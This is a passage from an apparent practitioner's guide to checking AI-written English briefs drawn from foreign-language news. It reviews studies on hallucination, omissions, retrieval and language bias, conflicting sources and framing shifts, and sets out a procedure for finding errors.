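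The results are weak evidence of which languages are riskier. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8 percent at one broadcaster to 40 percent at another, but each graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions, and EBU and BBC warn that they did not design the study to compare languages. English did not appear safer than the others, as the BBC found accuracy problems in 25 percent of its answers, against 20 percent for all broadcasters together. However, the BBC figure includes its own extra questions, and its journalists may also have been stricter.

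The chatbots have changed since then. At the time, ChatGPT's free version ran GPT-4o and Gemini's ran 2.5 Flash. The BBC's figure was already down from 31 percent in an earlier round, for which it collected answers in December 2024.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, February 2026) is a newer study that also tests answers. It put 2,100 factual questions, based on same-day reporting by six of the BBC's regional services, to six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This design is better for comparing languages because factual questions have right answers, so the results depend less on how strict each grader is. It still doesn't test whether a model can condense an article without changing it.

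Errors in summaries may be harder to find than errors in answers. In *Halluverse-M^3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to detect hallucinations in texts in several languages. The hallucinations involved a single entity, a relation between entities or a whole sentence. The models did consistently better on answers to questions than on summaries of dialogue, and even the strongest had trouble when a whole sentence was invented. An office should therefore be wary of a checking tool whose maker has tested it only on questions and answers.

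### Urdu newspapers since 1947

Khanum and Bashir (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested summaries of 120 Urdu newspaper articles published from 1947 onwards. The summaries were written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3, all since superseded. The articles covered religion, regional politics and civil-military relations, subjects on which a foreign ministry might well want a brief.

They found four kinds of distortion. The summaries left out politically or religiously relevant information, lost meanings that depended on the culture, and got facts wrong. Some also reversed the position the writer had taken in the Urdu. This is among the worst errors for a reader who wants to know where a newspaper stood on a military government. It is also harder to spot than a reversed fact, since the names, dates and events may all be correct.

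Articles from before 1990 fared much worse. Khanum and Bashir blame the lack of early Urdu journalism in the models' training data and errors in optical character recognition, the software that turns a scanned page into text. If a brief repeats a scanning error, it will match the extracted text, so a checker has to compare briefs of scanned articles with the image of the page.

The study doesn't show how common these distortions are in Urdu news generally, because Khanum and Bashir chose the articles deliberately rather than at random. The contrast between older and newer articles is the more useful result.

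### Where the figure of 33 to 60 percent comes from

*AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, November 2026) reports that language models hallucinate in translation at rates between 33 and nearly 60 percent, but it doesn't mention how the researchers chose the sentences. An official who relied on this article might rule out AI translation entirely.

The figure comes from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested plain translation out of English into 11 well-resourced languages. The test used only difficult sentences, each of which had already made a model hallucinate. To find them, four commercial models each translated about 4 million sentences, producing some 16 million translations, and three other models checked the results. Where at least two of the three found a hallucination, professional linguists reviewed the translation, and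 the 5,435 confirmed cases became the benchmark. Seventeen models then translated those sentences. The best, GPT-4o-mini, hallucinated on 33 percent of them, and most of the others on less than 58 percent. The usual range leaves out one small model that reached 84 percent.

Set against all 16 million translations, 5,435 hallucinations is about one in 3,000. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because the linguists never saw cases that the judges missed. But by Wu and colleagues' own measurements on the full collection, the rate peaked at about 0.24 percent, in texts of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and then rose again with length, which is a small argument against translating a long article in one go. (Splitting it up has a cost too, as the pirate shows.)

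The low rate is less reassuring than it looks. Wu and colleagues count four things as hallucination: leaving text untranslated, writing in the wrong language, repeating words, and adding information. A desk officer would notice the first three immediately, and for two of the four original models, about two thirds of the hallucinations were text in the wrong language. Only additions are a serious danger to a brief. In one case, a model rendered "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" in Chinese as a purchase on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, adding a plausible shop from its own knowledge.

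The four headings don't cover a missing "not", a wrong number or a swapped subject, so most of the errors in the table at the start of this section would go uncounted. The benchmark is not evidence that a third or more of ordinary translations are hallucinated, or that ordinary translations get the facts right.

### Does the source language still matter?

Some evidence suggests that for strong models, the choice of language matters much less than it used to. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš measured hallucination in long answers, adjusted for length, and found no correlation between a language's rate and how much digital text exists in it. Smaller models did hallucinate more. In a 2026 test of summaries, a model judge's scores barely differed across ten languages.

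The results from Ryu and colleagues partly fit this picture. Their smallest model's end-to-end consistency score was 2.39 points lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, while a larger model in the same family scored only 0.49 points lower. Much of the apparent effect of language is due to weak models, and current models are far stronger than either of these.

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) that translation systems hallucinated mainly in low-resource language pairs and when translating out of English, at rates well above 10 percent in some directions. Those systems are now obsolete, and a brief for an English-speaking official requires translation into English, where hallucinations were less common.

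Still, a drop of half a point matters somewhat, and the finding about long answers may not apply to summaries. A model answering a question can draw on facts it learned in English, but a model summarizing a Khmer newspaper has to understand the Khmer. If it misreads a sentence, its knowledge of Cambodia won't reliably correct the mistake. That knowledge may even make matters worse by helping the model produce a believable guess.

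When a strong model reads Russian, Arabic or Chinese, the language itself is probably no longer the main worry, and a checker's time is better spent on the claims that matter most to the decision. For Khmer, Burmese or Georgian, the language is still a reason for a human speaker to look at the source. These studies don't settle how often a leading model gets facts wrong when it writes English briefs from such languages. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) now provides data for part of an answer. Professional translators marked hallucinated passages in some 351,000 translations, with similar numbers for each of 38 language pairs, but the data cover only translation, not summarizing.

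The Urdu articles also suggest that a single label for a whole language can mislead. A model may read this week's Urdu news well and still do badly on a scanned newspaper from 1965. An office that has tested its system on current articles should test it again before using it on an archive.

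## Finding what was left out

Omissions are harder to notice than invented facts because the missing text isn't in the summary for a checker to question. If a brief says that the ministry "does not rule out suspending inspections", a reader can't tell from that sentence that the newspaper added "if talks fail".

A brief has to leave out nearly everything, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed what is missing. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems wrote English reports from Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news. Each request described the person asking as well as the topic. Eleven of the 50 topics came with descriptions of two different readers, because what belongs in a report depends on who will read it.

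### Why models miss a gap

Language models are much worse at noticing what is missing from a text than what has been added. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a poem and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. They also tested three of the models on copies with lines from Harry Potter inserted instead. Those three scored about 99.5 out of 100 at finding the inserted lines, but between 30 and 74 at finding the missing ones. The team argues that models miss gaps because they work by attending to pieces of text, and a gap contains no text. Scores rose by about 36 percent when the team marked where each missing line had been.

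Newer models have the same weakness. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reliably spotted wrong items added to a list of acceptable answers. But when items were removed from a complete list, it reported that something was missing no more often than it did when the list was intact.

The closest test to checking a brief comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) started with accurate notes of medical consultations and removed, added or altered one fact. Model judges then scored the flawed and intact notes against the transcript. Across eight designs, the judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when one had been removed, where 50 percent is chance. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times barely helped.

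Changing the task did help. The team had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version caught 25 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the intact ones. Another caught 37 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent. Even the second version missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission, and the task involved no translation.

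People don't seem to have the same trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. But the doctors caught only a quarter to a third of either kind, so human review doesn't guarantee that omissions will be found.

### Three stages at which material disappears

Many briefing systems start with a search. A retrieval program finds documents that seem relevant, a second program called a reranker puts them in order, and only the top few go to the model that writes the brief. Material can be lost at each step, as in this made-up example.

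| Stage | What happened | Where a checker can find the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | The search found no Persian report of the ministry's statement | Only in a new search |
| Retrieved but not used | The search found a Persian report, but the brief relies on two English ones | In the list of retrieved documents |
| Cut from a document that was used | The brief cites the Persian report but drops "if talks fail" | In the Persian report |

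A brief can match every document the model received and still mislead at the first stage, so comparing it with its sources won't reveal the problem. The remedies differ too. A better summarizer can't restore an article that the search never found. (Dropped hedges and attributions belong to the third stage, but their main effect is a framing shift.)

### What the search never finds

Two audits of Persian answers about Iran show how much depends on the search, partly because the first audit got this wrong. In January 2026, ASL19's *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* reported on a test by Factnameh (ASL19's Persian fact-checking service) and its research partner Gazzetta. Native speakers wrote 36 Persian prompts, covering six topics in six framings each. The topics included the nuclear programme, hijab and protests, and the framings included some in the state's vocabulary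 and some in the opposition's. Another 12 prompts in English provided a baseline.

The models in the report seemed to differ in the kinds of sources they used. ChatGPT most often used international outlets such as the Guardian and Euronews, and Claude relied on human rights groups. Gemini drew on BBC Persian and Persian Wikipedia, while Mistral tended to use semi-official Iranian outlets.

The team later discovered that some of these source preferences came from a different company's search engine. The team had sent its prompts through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. For DeepSeek and Mistral, OpenRouter had silently replaced the provider's own search with Exa, a US search index. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, published in August 2026, withdrew the claims about how those two models find sources and reported a new test.

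This time the team tested search and model separately. In one arm, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each used their own provider's search. In the other, the same five models plus DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max all used Exa. The team ran every prompt twice in each arm, which produced 1,152 answers. A Claude model scored each answer as 1 (aligned with the Iranian state's account), 2 (balanced) or 3 (opposed to the state's account).

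When the seven models used the same search index, their average scores ranged from 2.42 to 2.50. The five models tested with their own search had averages from 2.42 for Gemini to 2.61 for Claude. Gazzetta concludes that the search layer explains much of what had looked like traits of the models themselves. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because both ranges are narrow and between 4 and 21 percent of prompts received a different score on the second run.

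When searching with Exa, all seven models drew on much the same outlets, led by BBC Persian with 686 citations and Iran International with 247. Iran's communications ministry had 111. The models' sources differed more when they used their own search tools. GPT took two thirds of its citations from international bodies, campaign groups and academic sources, Claude favoured exile outlets, and Grok's largest source was English Wikipedia.

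On Exa, media outlets funded by foreign governments supplied 31 to 33 percent of each model's citations, while Iranian state and domestic sources supplied less than 16 percent. An official who wants to know what the Iranian government is telling its public could therefore receive a brief that cites media funded by other governments about twice as often as Iranian sources.

Gemini used its own search for only 21 percent of the Persian prompts, compared with 54 percent of the same prompts in English, and answered the rest from its training data. When models did use their provider's own search, two runs of the same prompt shared only 13 to 31 percent of their cited sites, so two briefs requested the same morning could rest on largely different evidence. With Exa as the search tool, the overlap was 78 to 88 percent.

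The wording of a prompt also affects which sources a search finds. Prompts in the state's vocabulary returned more sources that used it, and the answers reflected those sources. On Exa, the difference between the two political framings reached 1.5 points for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. Searching in both vocabularies would help a researcher find the full range of coverage.

The findings above cover answers to people asking mostly in Persian. A request in English probably gives English sources a further advantage. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measured how far documents rose in a search ranking after translation into the question's language. A large rise suggests that the search had undervalued the original because of its language. English documents had little room to rise, because the search already ranked them about as highly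 as documents in the question's language, and often higher.

### Documents found but left unused

A document that the search finds may still never reach the model. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, retrieved 50 Wikipedia passages for each of a set of questions in 13 languages, then used a reranker to choose five. Well over half of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question. One question asked who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*. The first five passages were in the question's language and didn't help, while the passage with the answer came tenth.

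To estimate how much this lowered the score, the team had models answer from each language's passages separately and kept the answer that best matched the correct one. The score rose by about 15 points out of 100. Some of that gain comes from having several attempts, but the experiment shows that the first search had often found the information needed.

The model that writes the brief can also overlook a document it has received. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave models several relevant documents in English and a sentence that one of the documents supported. They then translated only that document and checked whether the model still cited it. Llama-3.3 70B, the largest of the six models, chose the right document 86 percent of the time when it was in English, 75 percent when it was in Russian and 67 percent when it was in Arabic. Errors in the machine translations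 may explain part of the drop. The preference for English documents was strongest when the supporting document was in the middle of the input, and models sometimes cited English documents that were irrelevant to the question.

### When sources in different languages disagree

If a Russian newspaper names one person as head of a company and a German newspaper names another, a reader needs to know that the newspapers disagree. A brief that gives only one name leaves out half the evidence, even if that name is right.

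In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid contradictory statements in collections of news articles. Each collection mixed two languages from among Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish, and the longest ran to about 25,000 words. One article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, while another named John Ashwren. The researchers asked 12 models who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two statements and asked again. If a model changed its answer so that it matched the Chinese statement both times, for example, it was choosing by language.

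Models almost never mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.2 never gave both names in 2,400 attempts with short collections, and did so in only 13 of 2,400 with the longest. The prompt had asked for only a name, so it did not encourage models to discuss the evidence. In a smaller test without that instruction, models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. They cite other work in which leading models found about 60 percent of planted contradictions when asked to look for them, so asking explicitly for disagreements is worthwhile.

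When the answer depended on language, the models chose the Russian statement less often than those in each of the other four languages, at every collection length. In the longest collections, the estimated odds of their choosing the English statement over the Russian one were between about 7 to 1 and 38 to 1. They favored Chinese statements most in those collections, though the lead over Turkish was uncertain. The pattern was broadly the same for models from China and from Western countries. The models could find the same facts in collections entirely in Russian, so poor reading of Russian doesn't explain the result.

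However, language determined the answer in fewer than one in ten comparisons. The most lopsided result came from GPT-5 mini, which followed the English statement in 93 of 1,200 English-Russian comparisons and the Russian statement in 4. In the other 1,103, the model either chose on some other basis, such as a preference for one surname, or failed to find an answer.

A second study found a much larger effect. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an English Wikipedia article and an article on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. When the two conflicted, the models mostly answered from the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 56 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English. The preference remained when the researchers swapped which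 article held the original fact. After the swap, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's answer to 77 percent of questions in English and 20 percent of the same questions in the other language.

The larger figure is probably partly due to the simpler set-up, in which the question was always in the same language as one of just two documents. Östling and Kurfalı also found that models favoured the language of the prompt, but three of their five prompt languages matched neither statement. This explains only part of the difference, since language would have decided two cases in five if models had always followed the prompt's language when it matched a statement. The size of the effect evidently depends on the task, but both studies suggest that an official who asks in English is more likely to get the English-language account.

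The Wikipedia study also found that when the English article simply lacked the fact, the five commercial models used the foreign article almost equally well in either language. The three small open models showed gaps of 12 to 18 points between languages. A strong model can therefore bring a foreign report into an English brief if no English report contradicts it. The danger is greatest when the foreign press disputes the English version, which is often when an official most needs to read the foreign report.

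### Who disappears from a European Parliament debate

The European Parliament study by Cunningham and colleagues, first posted in July 2025 and since revised, measured what models left out of sources they had all received. Five models summarized 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. For each debate, each model wrote one English summary from the original multilingual transcript and another from the Parliament's official English translation. The debates are old because the Parliament stopped publishing such translations after that parliamentary term.

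To see whether a speech had survived, the researchers gave another model only the finished summary and a speaker's name, and had it reconstruct what that person had said. They then compared the reconstruction with the original speech. For a debate with $n$ speeches, the average score is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BERTScore}(s_i, \hat{s}_i),$$

where $s_i$ is a speech and $\hat{s}_i$ its reconstruction. A speaker who is missing from the summary scores zero. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found 96 percent of them accurate.

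A toy debate about office spending shows why the extra step is worthwhile. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste and Ringo would prefer pastries.

| Summary | Ordinary BERTScore | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo missing | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Faithful but reworded | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The ordinary score is higher for a summary that leaves out Ringo than for an accurate one in different words. Scoring each speaker separately ranks the accurate summary higher, but only by a small margin.

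In the real debates, the time at which someone spoke mattered more than their language. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores,

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2,$$

in which $\mu$ is the expected score and $x$ the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4 the three coefficients were −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. Halfway through the debate the right-hand side comes to −1.55, which gives a score of 0.17. The table shows the results of the same calculation for all five models, when they summarized in one pass and when they worked in stages.

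| Model | One pass: first | Middle | Last | In stages: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

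When summarising in one pass, both Claude models favoured the opening speakers, while the two small models favoured the closing ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 covered speakers most evenly.

Working in stages means first extracting the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from the speeches and then combining them. The figures in the table are for the two-level version, which raised the score for the middle of the debate in all five models but lowered the opening speakers' scores with the Claude models and GPT-5. A one-level version made the bias worse for Phi-4, raising the last speaker's score to 0.55 while the middle stayed at 0.08. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on the bias and lowered GPT-5's scores generally.

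The researchers measured a language's resources by its number of Wikipedia articles, and speakers of languages with fewer articles also scored lower. For speeches in the middle of a debate, the Claude models showed a clear penalty for languages other than English. Working in stages did not evidently help with these speeches, except for medium-resource languages with Haiku 4.5. The two small models represented all speakers in the middle so badly that the penalty was undetectable.

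The researchers expected the language penalty to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it persisted. They suggest the translations may have lost information, since the Parliament often translated through a third language.

The scoring method could also be responsible, because it always compares an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language. If the scoring program handles Maltese poorly, a Maltese speaker will score badly however good the summary is, and using an official translation won't help. The researchers acknowledge the limits of such programs in low-resource languages, and they had few speeches in those languages. The effect of position is therefore much better established than the effect of language.

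The study also found that the Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre parties had said, as did Phi-4's once it worked in stages. Someone following a foreign parliament through such summaries could get a distorted picture of the opposition even if every sentence in them were true.

### A procedure for finding omissions

**Omissions are easier to notice if the reader lists the expected points before reading the brief.** Someone who reads the brief first will tend to look for what it contains. The list should be based on the decision to be made. For a negotiator considering whether to leave the talks, it might include what the ministry threatened, under what conditions, when, who said so and whether anyone denied it.

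The list has to be short enough to use. In a trial round of the contest that Lawrie and colleagues describe, language models turned passages that assessors had highlighted into questions, and produced an average of 146 per report. When the assessors wrote the questions themselves, with the reader in mind, the average was 16. (They used these questions to calculate nugget coverage.)

A list based on the reader's needs can't cover surprises, such as a second ministry that objects to the threat. It therefore helps to have a speaker of the language, or a model that hasn't seen the brief, make a second list from the sources. Someone still has to decide which points on that list matter, and should write down the criteria. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without written criteria, the models agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Agreement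 was much better with criteria, although that test also used a different pair of models.

The system should record which sources it retrieved, which it passed to the model and which the brief cites, with a count by language at each stage. The numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Persian | Arabic | English | Persian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 30 | 10 | 40 | 38% |
| Passed to the model | 4 | 1 | 15 | 20% |
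| Cited in the brief | 1 | 0 | 8 | 11% |

The share of Persian articles falls most steeply between the first two rows, so the reranker is the first thing to examine. A falling share doesn't prove that anything important was lost, since 20 of the Persian articles might repeat one news agency report. Someone should read a few of the rejected articles to check. If the first row contains almost no Persian, the search needs to be repeated in Persian. Recording who publishes and funds the sources would also help, because 30 articles in Persian may still include nothing from inside Iran.

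**The checker can find omissions by looking for each expected point in the brief, then tracing the missing ones.** Asking about each point separately works better than asking whether the brief is complete. If a missing point appears in a cited document, the model cut it. If it appears only in an uncited document, the reranker or the model skipped that document. If it appears in neither, the checker should search again in the source language before concluding that nobody reported it. When the model received a long set of documents, running it again with their order reversed may recover points it missed because of where a document was placed.

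A reviewer should ask which missing points would change the decision. Suppose a negotiator's brief omits the number of inspectors, the name of the second official and the words "if talks fail". The negotiator can do without the first two, but omitting the third is a critical error. If a point like that is missing and nobody available can read the source, the brief should list the question as open.

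## Finding changes in certainty, blame and emphasis

A brief can include every point the reader needs, get every name and number right, and still leave the wrong impression. "Police shot two protesters" and "two protesters died in clashes with police" can describe the same evening, but an official who read only the second would not learn whom people there are likely to blame. Asking checkers about particular features of the wording works better than asking whether a brief "sounds slanted", because people disagree about what sounds slanted.

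### Six features to mark

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) sorts news summaries into framed and not framed. A framed summary steers the reader towards an interpretation, for example by emphasising some facts over others, using evaluative words or assigning responsibility. In one example, a human writer reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages in South Africa had contained donkey, water buffalo and goat, while a model wrote of a "growing scandal" and left out the study.

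A yes-or-no label is enough for comparing systems, but a checker has to know which words to fix. The label also describes only the summary, while the checker has to look for differences from the source, because a faithful summary of a furious editorial should convey the fury.

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) tests whether models can recognize and reverse framing while keeping the facts. It covers framing through evaluative words, agency (who is shown as acting) and salience (what the text makes prominent). For briefs, it helps to split salience into order and proportion, and to add certainty and attribution. The examples in the table are invented.

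| Feature | What to compare | In the source | In the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Whether something is possible, alleged, reported or confirmed | The army may withdraw | The army will withdraw |
| Attribution | Who makes each claim | The militia said it had taken the town | The militia has taken the town |
| Agency | Who acts, and on whom | Police shot two protesters | Two protesters died in clashes |
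| Loaded words | Words that praise, blame or alarm | The government | The regime |
| Order | What comes first | An offer of talks, then a threat | The threat, then the offer |
| Proportion | How much space each side gets | Two paragraphs for each party | Three sentences for one, a clause for the other |

Changes in either direction count, including those that make a claim less certain. If a brief calls a confirmed death toll "reported", an official may wait for a confirmation that already exists.

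### An allegation in four versions

The Wikipedia story mentioned earlier has a Korean reference summary and a Korean summary from each of the three methods. The quotations in the table come from Ryu and colleagues' English translations.

| Version | What happened to the man | His reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | He "was accused of manipulating" an online profile | The allegation was false |
| Translate-then-summarize | "Sanctions were imposed due to manipulation" | Completely false |
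| Summarize-then-translate | He was "officially accused" | False from beginning to end |
| End-to-end | "Suspicions were raised" about manipulation | Completely untrue |

All four versions include the denial, so a checker looking for omissions would find none there. But translating first turned the allegation into a fact, and summarizing first turned it into a formal accusation, which might lead an official to think a court or regulator was involved. The end-to-end version stayed closest to the reference.

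Translating the summaries into English also introduces framing shifts. The Korean phrase behind "due to" can also mean "on the grounds of", which leaves open whether the grounds were sound. In the summarize-first version, the Korean describes somebody who turned out to have formally accused the man. The English mentions the accusation but not who made it, which an official would probably want to know. A checker who reads only a translation can therefore mistake a shift made by the translator for one in the brief, or miss a shift in the brief that the translator removed.

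This one example doesn't show how often each method changes the framing. The reference is also a machine translation of an English summary, so a difference from it doesn't prove that a version departs from the article. The penalty, for instance, could be in the article.

### How often summaries change the tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tried to put a number on changes in framing. They had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the original:

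$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left(f_i^{\text{source}} \neq f_i^{\text{summary}}\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the label and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match.

| Model | Reviews with a changed label | Interviews with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

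The interviews are closer than the reviews to the material in a brief, and all four models changed the label in more than a fifth of them. Complete reversals between positive and negative occurred in less than 1 percent of interviews. Most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, turned 11.2 percent of the interviews from negative to neutral and 8.6 percent from neutral to negative. Some of these may be borderline texts that GPT-4o-mini could have labelled either way. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which accounts for most of Phi-3-mini's high rate.

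The score does not detect the changes that matter most in a brief. "The ministry does not rule out suspending inspections" and "the ministry will suspend inspections" would probably get the same label. An allegation and a proven offence probably would too, since both are negative. As one remedy, Alessa and colleagues tried making the model less likely to choose negative words. This would be a bad idea for briefs, because an angry statement from a foreign government should still read as angry.

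All four models are now old, and the texts were in English. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures from a much larger sample, also only for English. The tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet, summarized 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets.

| Tone | Articles with it that got a milder summary | Articles without it whose summary gained it |
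|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

These percentages aren't comparable with those of Alessa and colleagues, because each column covers only some of the articles. But they show a clearer direction, with the browsers usually making the news calmer. Fear was a partial exception, because in some cases they added it at almost the same rate as they reduced it. Chrome reduced fear in 20 percent of the articles that expressed it and introduced it into 15 percent of those that didn't.

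The browsers also made politically slanted articles more neutral. Edge did so for 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference between the two. Across all three browsers, summaries toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41.2 against 22.6 percent). Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how the articles expressed their views rather than a preference in the tools. Either way, an office that follows a foreign country's press has reason to test its own tool on newspapers from opposing camps.

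Pastorino and Moosavi's results seem to show the opposite. They studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 models, all older than the browser tools, and found that the larger models often framed the news more than human writers did. In political news, about 53 percent of the human-written summaries contained framing, and nearly all the more capable models had a higher rate. The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. A summary can be calmer than a partisan article and still be more slanted than a BBC journalist's sentence. A one-sentence limit also forces a model to choose a single angle.

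The framing rates are rough estimates. Three GPT models voted on each summary, and experts checked 320 of the verdicts. The experts agreed with 77.8 percent of the "framed" verdicts, and found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the models had passed as unframed. If the models call a share $p$ of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

$$FR = 0.778\,p + 0.163\,(1 - p).$$

The correction makes the averages more realistic but compresses the differences between systems, because corrected rates can only range from 16.3 percent, for a system with no "framed" verdicts, to 77.8 percent.

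Loaded wording in the source can also affect what a brief puts first, or whether an article gets a brief at all. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, had four Chinese models rate the severity of events from Chinese headlines on a five-point scale. Emotional wording, combined with an approximate number, raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points. A positive version lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. When the models also received the article, the effect of the emotional wording shrank by 54 to 80 percent. A system that sorts foreign news by headline will tend to favor outlets that write emotional headlines, so it should use the articles as well.

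### Telling the model whose side it is on

Instructions about the reader can change the framing too. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 summarize 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The judgments, prompts and summaries were in German. One prompt only asked for a summary. Others told the model it was an impartial judge, a prosecutor who had to weigh evidence on both sides, or a lawyer acting for one party.

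Summaries for the lawyers included fewer of the facts in the judgment than summaries for a judge or with no specified reader. Three people with Swiss legal training also rated the summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's summaries for defence lawyers favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its summaries for prosecutors.

An automatic measure found much less. It compares how many of the favourable and unfavourable facts survive:

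$$B = \frac{\text{favourable facts kept}}{\text{favourable facts in the judgment}} - \frac{\text{unfavourable facts kept}}{\text{unfavourable facts in the judgment}}.$$

A summary that kept eight of ten facts favourable to the defence and six of ten unfavourable ones would score 0.2. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the average score was 0.012 for the defence lawyer's prompt, 0.001 for the prosecutor's and 0.047 for the prompt that named no role. By this measure, the prompt with no role favoured the defence more than the defence lawyer's prompt did, but the scores varied so much between set-ups that the order means little.

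The lawyers' prompts may explain why people saw such a strong slant. They told the model to begin with arguments for the client, back them with facts and rebut likely objections. A model could follow those instructions while keeping a similar balance of facts, and still produce a summary that reads as a case for the defence. If the model did this, the slant was mostly in order and wording, which a count of facts can't detect.

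Models predictably argue for a client when told to, but a request for a brief can also cause this by accident. A user who writes "Summarize this for a team that wants to keep the talks alive" reveals a preferred answer. The user could instead specify only the questions, as in "Summarize what the ministry has threatened, and on what conditions." Cho and colleagues also worry that models will infer a user's role from earlier conversations. They didn't test this, but starting each brief in a new session is an easy precaution.

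### What translation adds

All of these tests except the Wikipedia example used a single language. Translation creates further problems because some languages express certainty and attribution in ways that English doesn't. In Turkish, *bakan istifa etti* means that the minister resigned, while *bakan istifa etmiş* usually means that the speaker has heard or inferred it. German newspapers often report a denial and continue with a sentence such as *er habe nichts gewusst*, in which only the verb form shows that this is still the minister's claim. A translator who writes "the minister resigned" or "he knew nothing" has translated every word but presented a report as fact. A faithful translation would add "reportedly" or "he said".

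Slogans are harder, because there may be no English phrase with the same force. Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues (2026) reported in *Much remains unclear after U.S., Israel and Iran agree*, an Associated Press article carried by PBS, that government supporters in Tehran chanted "Death to America, death to Israel, death to compromisers!" after a ceasefire was announced in April 2026. The Persian for the first part, *marg bar Âmrikâ*, literally means "death to America". But *marg bar* is also the standard opening of a hostile political chant, and Iranians protesting against their own government have shouted *marg bar diktator*, "death to the dictator". Some translators prefer "down with", and a mural in central Tehran reads "Down with the U.S.A." in English. Ali Khamenei said in 2015 that the slogan was aimed at American policies, not the American people, although he had an obvious interest in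 promoting that reading.

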